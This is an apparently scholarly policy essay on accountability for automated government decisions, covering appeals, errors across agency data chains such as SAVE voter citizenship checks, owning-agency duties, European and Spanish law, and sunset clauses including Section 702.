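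A reviewer can err by leaving a wrong result in place or by changing a right one. In a survey of oversight policies, Green was pessimistic about people's ability to avoid these mistakes, but the evidence from real decisions is more mixed.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused a system to miscalculate some risk scores. Staff there take calls about possible child abuse, see a risk score and decide whether to send an investigator. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They couldn't see the correct score, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

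*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges deciding bail made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent of judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of relevant information that it lacked, and to have been less swayed by striking details.

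*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. The recommendations didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate, but letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. The two bail studies covered different courts and tools, so neither settles whether judges in general should defer to software.

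Civil servants have taken part in fewer experiments. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other information contradicted the advice they were given, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily if it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants in the third didn't, possibly because a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents had just made Dutch officials alert to discrimination.

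A larger problem may be that a reviewer who sees one refused applicant at a time has little chance of noticing bias, such as a program refusing too many women. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair program or a discriminatory one. Those who got the discriminatory program followed its advice about as often as those who got the fair one.

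These people were all making a first decision. An appeal reviewer should have an easier task, because the claimant points out the mistake and may bring a document that proves it. But no study here measured how often reviewers correctly decide appeals against software decisions.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, but the combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI. An employee who can make phone calls is probably better than a fraud model at finding out who earned the wages on a record, and probably worse at estimating how common fraud is among people with a certain work history. The reviewer should therefore concentrate on finding out who earned the wages.

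The reviewer could also judge the case before seeing the system's score. The Defender of Rights suggests giving an official the same task as the algorithm and having the official choose between the two results if they differ. This would take too long for a million routine decisions, but there are usually far fewer appeals.

### How many people appeal and win

Good figures on appeals against automated decisions are scarce because agencies rarely separate them from other appeals. A useful comparison is Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require approval before treatment. According to the health policy organisation KFF (2025), they refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at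 least in part.

That comes to about 306,000 successful appeals, while some 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the unchallenged refusals may be lower than four-fifths. KFF's figures also combine decisions made by software with those made by people. But since four in five appeals succeeded, many of the unchallenged refusals were probably mistakes too.

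The type of review also affects how often decisions are overturned. In recent years the Social Security Administration has approved roughly 15 per cent of disability claims at reconsideration, where an examiner mostly works from the file, and around half at hearings before a judge. The hearing itself explains only part of the difference. Judges see claimants in person and hear new evidence, but by then more claimants have lawyers, some have become sicker and others have given up.

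Landau and colleagues describe why people don't appeal. Appeals involve confusing paperwork and time off work or away from caring for relatives. People on low incomes can seldom afford a lawyer, and free legal services can take only a small share of cases. One participant in their workshop, a woman with severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho Medicaid agency after it adopted an automated assessment of her needs.

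In an invented example, an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year, and 40,000 of them wrongly go against the person concerned. If 10 per cent of those people appeal (4,000) and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 2,800 decisions and leaves 37,200 errors in place.

Better reviewers would help only a little. Even if all 4,000 appeals succeeded, 36,000 errors would remain. Doubling the number of people who appeal, at the same success rate, would correct 5,600 errors and still leave 34,400. An agency that wants to fix more mistakes should therefore improve the letter, the deadline and the form before it retrains its reviewers.

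The published reversal rate could also be misleading. Suppose that 8,000 people whom the agency had rightly refused also appeal, and reviewers wrongly reverse 800 of those refusals. The agency would report 3,600 reversals in 12,000 appeals, or 30 per cent. Nobody could tell from that figure that reviewers had corrected 2,800 mistakes, missed another 1,200 and made 800 new ones. Somebody would have to reinvestigate a sample of appeals to find out.

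### Correcting everyone in the same position

Supporters of the appeal respond to the 37,200 by saying that when one person wins because the system is at fault, the agency should look for everyone else with the same problem and correct their cases too. Cohen and colleagues would make this the main purpose of appeals. Landau and colleagues also want agencies to track the number and type of challenges, and to be ready to redesign or abandon a system.

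Searching past cases for the same error has worked in the United States without any AI. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected the Social Security Administration's method for deciding disabled children's claims. The agency compared each child with a list of medical conditions and refused those who didn't match it, without assessing how the illness affected that child's life. It later agreed to reopen hundreds of thousands of old refusals. That took a national class action and years of work, but a statute could require agencies to search for similar cases after an ordinary appeal.

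How much a search for similar errors would achieve depends on why the errors happened. If 24,000 of the 40,000 wrong decisions in the example came from one fault, such as spreading annual wages evenly over the year, a single appeal could reveal it and the agency could fix all 24,000. Individual appeals at the same rates would correct another 1,120 of the remaining 16,000. That would leave 14,880 errors, compared with 37,200 if the agency relied on individual appeals alone. If each error had its own cause, a search would find no related cases to correct.

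In the woman's case, one mistyped number may have put somebody else's wages under her name, and correcting her record would help nobody else. Or the employer may have sent a file with misaligned columns, which gave hundreds of people the wrong wages. A reviewer who restored her payment without asking which had happened would never find the other people affected. The statute should therefore require reviewers to record the cause of each error as well as the result.

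Agencies would have a reason to avoid a wide search for similar mistakes. They could pay each person who complained and describe every mistake as a one-off, much as Robodebt's officials accepted around 210 tribunal defeats without appealing while the scheme continued. Reviewers might also become less willing to find for a claimant if one ruling could cost millions. It would be safer for the reviewer to decide only the individual case and for an auditor outside the agency to read the recorded causes and order a search.

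Reopening old cases can also harm people. A search might reveal that the same fault had led the agency to overpay thousands of claimants, who would have spent the money long ago and never asked for a review. The Finnish rule on refusals is a sensible model. Software could correct decisions in claimants' favour as soon as the agency had fixed the fault, but an official would have to examine each case before reducing a payment or asking for money back.

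## Can one agency own a decision that passes through several?

In the invented case, staff at each agency did only their own part, so nobody is responsible for finding out who earned the wages under the woman's name. The owning-agency duty would make the paying agency responsible, but it could do this only if it had enough power over records and software it doesn't own.

### How small error rates add up

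A chain can perform badly overall even when every participant in it has good figures. Suppose a contractor loads employers' wage reports into the database, the wage agency matches them to people on benefits, another agency scores the matches and the paying agency applies the threshold. Suppose each gets 98 per cent of cases right, and a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely.

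The chance that a case passes through all four stages without an error is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92.2 per cent. Nearly 8 per cent of cases contain at least one error, although each participant can truthfully report a rate of 2 per cent. In a million cases, that is about 78,000 people, compared with the 20,000 that any one participant would find in its own work. To keep the error rate for the whole chain to 2 per cent, each participant would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

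In practice, errors often fall on the same people. Someone who has changed her name, for example, may be hard for every system to match. If all four participants went wrong on the same people, only 2 per cent of cases would contain an error. Some errors are also harmless, such as a wage error too small to affect the benefit. To find out how many people lose money, somebody has to follow a sample of cases from the employer's report to the final letter, and no participant has much reason to do that for the others.

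### How SAVE checks voters' citizenship

Lawsuits have revealed one such real chain in unusual detail. Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. An agency generally used an immigration number to look up one person at a time, then decided for itself whether that person was eligible. In March 2025, President Trump ordered Homeland Security to help states check their voters. Two months later, the department connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload lists of names.

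The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how states use SAVE, a Homeland Security system, to check voters' citizenship. A state sends Homeland Security each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. Homeland Security passes these to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match its file and whether the file lists the person as a citizen. Homeland Security then gives the state a result. If SAVE can't confirm that a voter is a citizen, the state has to ask the voter for proof. In Texas, the secretary of state uploaded the list of voters, but county officials wrote to the voters and cancelled registrations.

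Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens. They don't have to report the change until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so the agency's file may still list them as foreigners. The file can be good enough for Social Security's purposes but wrong for voting, much as the tax office's annual figures were wrong for Robodebt's fortnightly benefits. Social Security had warned that its citizenship data "may not be current" if somebody used it for another purpose, according to the record reviewed by the trial judge in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026). Homeland Security still assumed the data was accurate, although its own privacy staff had noted that the data could produce false results.

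A federal official told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship records were in Homeland Security's own files, according to emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. But SAVE could search those files only with a voter's immigration number, which people don't give when they register to vote.

Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties that had begun checking the people flagged, and found that more than 5 per cent of those flagged there were citizens. The true share is probably higher, because some citizens won't have answered the letter they were sent.

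SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, north of Dallas. Twelve proved they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their forms that they weren't, and staff had registered them anyway, so SAVE did find some real mistakes. Nobody had established the status of the other 58, and the county removed those who missed the deadline. It also temporarily cancelled the registration of Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had been a citizen for more than a decade, according to WPXI's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*.

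Missouri told counties to stop flagged voters from casting ballots while the state checked the results. After Homeland Security added passport data, St. Louis County's list fell from 691 people to 133.

Homeland Security's accuracy figure for SAVE happens to match the invented example. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department's employees got the right answer in 98 per cent of manual checks in 2025, down from 99 per cent a year earlier, and that the department lowered its target to 97 per cent. The figure covers only those employees' work, not what a county did with the result, such as cancelling a registration because a letter had gone to an old address.

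### Who answered for the flags

Every participant had a reason to think the decision belonged to somebody else. Social Security vouched for its data only when used in its own programmes. Brian Broderick, who leads the verification division at the Homeland Security branch that runs SAVE, told reporters that states had to decide whom to keep on their rolls. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the results before sending them to counties because it isn't an investigative agency.

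That left the county clerks, who complained that they had little guidance. Several didn't think to ask the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and keeps proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a licence. Travis County did obtain that information, and learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the same state government that had sent out the list.

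In court, federal lawyers said that any harm to voters came from the independent actions of states. Texas answered that it did further checks and never cancelled a registration based solely on SAVE. In its *Texas Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), it also argued that there was no discrete decision to challenge, and called the move to bulk searches a "software-customer-service improvement".

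Sooknanan rejected these arguments. She reasoned that when the federal government tells a state that a voter may not be a citizen, a demand for proof is a predictable result, and having to meet that demand is itself an injury. In June 2026 she set aside the 2025 changes to SAVE because they violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, which limits what federal agencies may do with personal records.

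On 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended her ruling during the appeal in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), which let the government use SAVE again. The justices split 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority agreed that a wrongly flagged voter could probably sue, but thought the challengers would probably lose, because a 1996 immigration law protects the exchange of citizenship information with Homeland Security "notwithstanding any other provision" of law.

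States kept acting on the flags until election day. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 voters two days before early voting began, and Utah sent ballots listing only federal races to more than 4,000 people who hadn't answered its letters, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), a statement on the midterms. The federal government said it had found 185 noncitizens on Nevada's voter rolls, but state officials replied that all 185 were citizens, according to Financial Express's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump plea over 20,000 ballots*.

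The litigation has been about whether agencies may share the data. Even a complete victory for the voters would not have made any one agency responsible for correctly determining whether a person is a citizen.

### Student records and the choice of owner

A shorter chain in 2025 shows why agencies shouldn't be free to choose which of them owns a decision. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, ran about 1.3 million international students' names through a national crime database. The search produced some 16,000 matches, which staff narrowed to about 6,400, according to the American Institute of Physics. At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), a government lawyer explained that ICE had passed the matches to the State Department, which asked ICE to terminate certain students' records. ICE then terminated them.

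An official told the judge that ICE had acted "at the instruction of leadership", CNN reported. He also described the terminations as a flag for schools to investigate. The government's lawyer conceded that the wording in the records was not necessarily right and suggested that a contractor might be at fault, according to KION. One student, Mansi Bushireddy, received a notice that cited a "criminal record" without saying which one. She suspected it meant a shoplifting charge that had been dismissed two years earlier, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

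The court treated ICE's termination of the student's record as a final decision that she could challenge. But no court can review the State Department's decisions to revoke visas using ICE's lists, according to a footnote by the judge quoted in Inquisitr's *Federal Judge Criticizes ICE Over Student Visa Terminations, Restores Indian Student’s Status*. If the two agencies could have chosen the decision's owner themselves, they would have had a strong reason to pick the State Department. A statute should therefore set the rule for choosing the owner and let a person appeal the owner's decision even if an earlier participant is exempt from review.

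### Contractors as part of the chain

Private firms often build the software that decides who is eligible for state benefits. Just before Christmas 2022, Robert Austin and his young daughter were living in a car in El Paso, Texas. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and Medicaid for her. They qualified for all three, but the state refused them, and nobody he called could explain why. According to The Contrarian, legal aid lawyers traced the refusals to the state's eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte built. The lawyers said the system had wrongly turned away thousands of people.

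Deloitte and other contractors also built Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system, at a cost of more than $400 million. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge found that the system sometimes did not load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and reached the wrong result. The claimants had sued the head of the state's Medicaid programme in 2020, not Deloitte, and the judge held the state responsible for unlawfully ending people's coverage.

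That is the right person to sue, because the state chose the software and owes people the coverage. But an agency may be unable to fix a system it is responsible for. A Deloitte executive told KFF Health News in 2024 that states own these systems and direct how they operate. Yet a state that wants a change may have to order it from the same firm, pay for it and wait. Unless the state has secured the right to test the code or bring in another firm, it has little control over the system it owns.

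Payment terms can make the problem worse. Since January 2026, Medicare contractors have used AI to screen certain treatments in six states. The Contrarian points out that these contractors earn money from the savings their refusals produce. An agency that must answer for wrong refusals should not pay another participant in a way that rewards them. The owning-agency clause should therefore cover contracts as well as data, and bar an agency from signing any contract that leaves it unable to explain or correct a result or to suspend the software.

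### The Computer Matching Act

Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1988, after agencies had begun comparing files by computer to find people who were claiming too much. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act bars an agency from giving records to another agency for a matching programme without a written agreement. The agreement must set out the programme's purpose and legal authority, the records involved, how the agencies will verify results and notify people, and what they know about the data's accuracy. It lasts up to 18 months, and a board inside the agency can extend it for another year.

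The duty to verify a match and hear from the person before cutting a benefit is stricter than anything in OMB's AI memorandum. The agency must send the person its findings and allow time to contest them, generally at least 30 days unless the programme sets its own period. Verifying income includes checking the amount, when the person had it and whether they had access to it for their own use. The board can waive verification only for a narrow class of highly reliable data about identity and benefits already paid.

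If the agencies in the invented case had followed these rules, which come from a 38-year-old statute, somebody would have asked the woman or the employer about the wages before the payment stopped. That would have helped her more than a more accurate fraud model. A check that caught nine in ten of the faulty cases in the earlier example would cut their share from nearly 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

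However, the Act doesn't make any one agency the owner of the whole decision. It regulates exchanges between agencies that supply records and those that receive them, so three agencies could have two lawful agreements and no document that describes the whole chain. The Privacy Act has a similar gap. It requires the public notice for each federal system of records to give the title and address of the official responsible for that system, but it doesn't require a notice for a decision that uses three systems.

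The Act is also narrow. It mainly covers federal benefits, related debts and federal employees' records, and its definition of a matching programme doesn't mention voting. The challengers to SAVE made claims under the Act, but Sooknanan decided the case on other grounds.

It would be worth extending a little-known provision that requires a source agency to stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the recipient isn't verifying matches or giving notice. Under a general version of that rule, Social Security could not have kept sending citizenship data to a system after its warning was ignored. But the Supreme Court's reading of the 1996 immigration law might prevent such a rule from applying to citizenship information, so Congress would have to state expressly that the new duty applies despite that law.

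### Lead agencies in environmental permitting

A company that wants to build a pipeline may need approval from several federal agencies. Under 2023 amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act, those agencies must choose a lead agency based on factors such as their expertise and how much of the project each one controls. The lead agency sets the timetable and supervises a single environmental review that all of them use. If the agencies haven't chosen a lead within 45 days of a request, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality can be asked to choose.

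This tie-breaker would be useful for automated decisions, where each agency may prefer that another be responsible. But the lead agency doesn't take over the others' powers. The Army Corps of Engineers still decides whether the company may fill in a wetland. The company gets one timetable and one document, but it then needs decisions from several agencies.

A claimant needs more than coordination. The pipeline company knows about the review from the beginning and can pay people to chase every agency, while the woman learns that several agencies were involved only after her money stops. If one agency gathered the other two agencies' answers, she would make fewer phone calls but still have no income.

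### Joint controllers in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation is a controller if it decides why and how to use personal data. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers under Article 26. They must agree who does what and make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Whatever they agree, people can exercise their rights against any of them.

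Article 82 applies the same idea to compensation. A controller responsible for some of the harm caused by shared processing may have to pay for all of it, so the injured person doesn't have to work out who contributed what. The controller can then recover the others' shares from them. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm.

But agencies in a chain may not count as jointly responsible for the whole decision. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online clothes shop whose pages included Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop shared responsibility for collecting and sending the data but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. The wage agency in the invented case could make the same argument. It decided to supply the wage data, perhaps together with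 the agency that scores it, but had no say in when the paying agency would stop a benefit.

### Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015

Spanish law comes closest to requiring a named owner before anything goes wrong. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers administrative acts carried out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee's direct involvement. Before automating such acts, the administration must establish which body or bodies will define the system's specifications, program, maintain and supervise it, control its quality and, where appropriate, audit it and its source code. It must also state which body is responsible for the purposes of a legal challenge ("responsable a efectos de impugnación").

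The article allows several bodies to do the technical work but gives the citizen a single body to challenge, so she doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A 2021 decree also requires central government bodies to publish the decision to automate on their official websites, including where to appeal and by what date.

The duty has two limits that an American version should avoid. It doesn't apply once an employee takes a direct part, so an agency may be able to escape it by having a clerk click "approve". It also doesn't expressly allow the body responsible for appeals to change another body's data or program. A Spanish court could overturn the decision to stop the woman's payment, but Article 41 alone would not get the wages corrected.

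### Correcting another agency's record

The model clause makes the agency that acts on a flag responsible for the result. That works for the woman, because the paying agency chose to rely on the score and can restore her money. It works less well for the voters in Texas. A county cancelled Nel's registration, but it hadn't decided to use SAVE, couldn't see Social Security's file and had no authority over either federal agency. Responsibility should fall on the body that chose to rely on the flags and could have stopped the process, which in Texas was the secretary of state's office. States already sign an agreement with Homeland Security before they use SAVE, so Congress could require each agreement to name the responsible body.

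Even a well-chosen owner will often lack the power to change a record. The wage agency may have good reasons to refuse a correction, since dozens of programmes may use its database and the paying agency could be mistaken. The Privacy Act gives citizens and permanent residents a right to ask a federal agency to correct its records. If the agency agrees, it must tell the other agencies that, according to its own records, it sent the information to. If it refuses, the person can add a statement of disagreement, which the agency must include whenever it later discloses the disputed record.

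Congress could let the owning agency make that request on the claimant's behalf, with the 30-day limit in the model clause. Once a reviewer has found that the wages aren't hers, the paying agency should also have the power to block that record from stopping her payment again, without anyone else's cooperation, and should use it. She could then still pay her rent even if the database stays wrong for months.

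Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the mistake. Homeland Security sent corrected results to Missouri and four other states in November 2025, and Missouri sent its counties further revised lists in January. ICE restored Bushireddy's student record, but it still shows the termination because the system can't delete its history. An official who sees that record in five years may not know that a court found the termination unlawful, so the correction should include the reason it was made.

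### Ownership without a central database

An agency that must explain and correct a whole decision may ask for copies of all the data behind it. Homeland Security would be the obvious owner of SAVE, since it runs the website that connects states to the other databases. But SAVE already collects more than a state needs. When a state submits the last four digits of a Social Security number and they match a record, Social Security gives Homeland Security the full number to keep in Homeland Security's records.

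Broderick said that when SAVE flags a voter as a noncitizen, Homeland Security also receives a referral for possible criminal investigation. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the administration can use SAVE in its project to compile lists of adult citizens in every state. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a separate "data lake" at the same branch of Homeland Security that combines Social Security numbers with biometric, tax, employment and medical records.

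Congress foresaw this danger in 1988 and wrote into the matching law that nothing in it authorises a national data bank that merges records from different agencies, or a direct link between their computer systems. A statute that makes one agency responsible for a decision should contain the same limit. To deal with the woman's case, the paying agency needs the disputed wage record, its source and the reasons for the score, but not everybody else's wages. It could ask the wage agency about her alone and delete the answer when the case is over.

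Someone still has to review the whole chain, since errors build up between agencies. Cohen and colleagues propose a government-wide Office of Government Integrity to oversee how agencies use technical systems and data and to disclose abuses. Such an office could follow a few hundred randomly chosen cases from start to finish. It could also check that an owning agency wasn't using its position to collect more data than it needed. Because the office wouldn't decide anyone's benefits, it would have less reason to defend the results than the agencies would.

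### Answering first and recovering later

Congress could make the owning agency responsible in two ways. The first, full ownership, would give the paying agency control of the whole chain. It could change the rule that produces the flags, replace the fraud model and set standards for the wage data. This makes sense when a single department runs every stage, or when the other participants are contractors who must follow its instructions. It would not work for a wage database that serves dozens of programmes, because each paying agency could demand different changes.

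The alternative, as in Article 82, is to require one agency to put things right first and let it recover the cost from the others later. The paying agency would restore the woman's money, explain the mistake and pay any compensation the law allowed, even if the wage agency was at fault. She wouldn't have to wait for the agencies to settle the cost between themselves, and the wage agency would keep control of its database.

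Speed matters more to a claimant than a correct division of blame. The Contrarian describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana whose benefits the state stopped after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Indiana had hired IBM to modernise its welfare system under a $1.3 billion contract, which it cancelled in 2009. The two sued each other in 2010, and claimants forced to wait for the state's highest court to rule would have waited nine years. In 2019 that court upheld an award to Indiana of $128 million, less about $50 million that the state owed IBM.

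Federal agencies rarely sue each other to recover costs, and under a long-standing rule one agency generally doesn't pay for damage to another's property, since both belong to the same government. Congress would have to authorise payments between them. Otherwise the paying agency would bear every cost, and the wage agency would have little reason to improve its records.

A fixed charge would be simpler than arguing about each case. For example, an agency or contractor could owe the paying agency $200 whenever a reviewer found that its record had wrongly stopped a benefit. The paying agency would then have a reason to blame its suppliers, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of the reviewers' findings. But if misaligned columns in an employer's file gave 500 people the wrong wages and stopped their benefits, the wage agency would owe $100,000, which would probably lead it to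 check the file.

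## Does an expiry date make legislators look again?

A statute normally stays in force until legislators vote to change it. If Congress gave agencies permanent authority to stop payments automatically and the fraud model in the invented case performed badly, the model's critics would need a new law to withdraw the authority. The President could veto the bill, and 34 senators could uphold the veto. Under a sunset clause, the authority ends on a fixed date unless the software's supporters pass a new law. Forty-one senators could then block renewal by refusing to end debate.

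An expiry date works only if the agency has no other authority to automate decisions. American agencies can generally do this without special permission, so a statute that only allowed automation for five years might change nothing when it expired. Congress would first have to ban automated decisions that the statute didn't authorise.

### Powers, budgets and single systems

The model clause would end an agency's power to automate a class of decisions, such as stopping benefits on suspicion of fraud. The agency could still stop payments, but an official would have to judge each case, including any the software had started but not finished. Past decisions normally stand when a power expires. If the software stopped the woman's payment on the last day of the five years, it would stay stopped until she won an appeal, so the statute should state that her right to appeal continues after the power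 expires.

An expiry date on funding does much less to make legislators look again at a programme. Congress often sets up a programme in one law and funds it in another. It may also pass an authorisation of appropriations, which guides later Congresses on how much to spend. When that guidance expires, the agency keeps its powers, and staff go on deciding cases as long as Congress keeps providing money.

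Congress could also set an end date on its permission for a single system, as O'Keefe suggests for particularly risky ones. If the permission expired, the agency would keep its other software, and staff would finish pending cases by hand or with another approved tool. The agency would also have to preserve the old system and its records, because people would still be appealing against the system's decisions.

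Who renews the authority matters too. Data-matching agreements between federal agencies expire, but a board inside the agency can extend them, so no legislator has to review them.

### Section 702

The best-known American power with an expiry date is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

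Congress created the Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with some short extensions in between. In 2024 it also wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches about Americans into law. The FBI's own count of those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The fall began before the 2024 law, so the law can't explain all of it, but an agency that will soon need Congress to renew its power has a good reason to behave better.

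The count may also be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished court ruling that criticised agencies for using filter tools to look up Americans without logging the searches. Legislators who relied on the official count would not have known about the unlogged searches.

The 2026 deadline produced months of negotiation and several short extensions. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew the power until April 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches about Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The same bill would have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

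By then, much of the argument was about matters other than the surveillance power itself. Democrats refused to support an extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that the House rejected a temporary extension by 198 votes to 218. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for trying to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass. The power lapsed on 12 June 2026, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline for renewing it.

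Collection continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders and instructions to companies remain valid until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can run until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). At the time of the lapse, Defense One (2026) noted that it was less clear whether agencies could add new targets. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

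That safety net spared the agencies a sudden loss of the power, but it also let Congress miss the deadline with little consequence. As of early December, Congress hadn't renewed the power. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had urged Republicans to act before his own party took control, because a renewal in 2027 would be "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). Some supporters wanted to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate on requiring warrants, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

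If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. But in June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An agency that lost its authority to automate could look for a similar substitute, so the ban on automation outside the statute matters as much as the expiry date.

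### Spending after the authorisation has expired

About 457 federal programmes with expired authorisations received nearly $500 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*. Twenty-three laws accounted for $450 billion of this. The Congressional Budget Office, which produces the underlying figures, counts authorisations rather than programmes, and one programme can have several. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 512 expired authorisations for 2026, with $494 billion in funding.

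Many of these dates passed long ago. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* reports that nearly two-thirds of the money went to activities whose authorisations had expired more than ten years earlier. The oldest dated from 1980. House and Senate rules discourage such spending, but both chambers have often waived them.

These programmes are legal, since Congress voted for the money, and legislators may have examined them while writing the budget. But hundreds of authorisations expired without anyone having to renew them, because the programmes continued anyway. A sunset clause for automated decisions should therefore forbid an agency to run the software after the expiry date, even if money remains in its budget. A later Congress could still extend the authority in one line of a spending bill, and no statute can prevent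 that.

### Texas

Texas has tied expiry dates to a regular review since 1977. State law sets a date on which an agency ceases to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency evaluates itself, and the commission's staff investigate and publish their own report. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing and votes on its recommendations. An agency that the legislature does not continue can have up to a year to wind down.

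The commission has 134 bodies on its schedule and expects to review an average of 22 every two years. It now asks, as a standard question, whether an agency uses AI, how it oversees the systems and how they affect its work. The commission does not take up individual complaints or appeals, so an agency could pass its review without anyone checking whether it had wrongly stopped a particular person's benefit.

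In 603 reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. If each abolition followed a separate review, about 84 per cent of reviews left the agency or programme in existence. Even so, legislators have enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001, so the threat of abolition has mostly served to push through reforms.

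Even abolishing an agency may change less than it seems to. The commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in important parts of its work. In 2025 the legislature let the agency expire by not passing a bill to continue it, but kept the lottery and moved it to another department.

Legislators can also postpone the expiry dates. A 2023 Texas bill changed the insurance department's date from 2025 to 2029, and a 2025 bill changed the juvenile justice department's from 2027 to 2031. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the 2024–25 cycle could not be abolished through the review process.

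The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that lobbyists use these bills to enlarge government, because legislators have to pass a bill to keep an agency from expiring. It wants to remove the "must pass" element and have the commission concentrate on cutting. But without the threat of expiry, an agency could ignore recommendations it disliked.

Some Republicans in Congress want a federal version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act of 2025* (2025) would abolish any agency that Congress did not reauthorise at least once every 12 years, after a report from a 13-member commission. In that time, an agency could replace a fraud-detection model several times before Congress had to consider the first one.

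### France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

The closest precedent for a time-limited AI statute is a French law passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law of 19 May 2023 let the authorities use software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The permission ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended.

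A government decree listed eight things that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a closed area
- somebody on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- dangerously dense crowds
- fires

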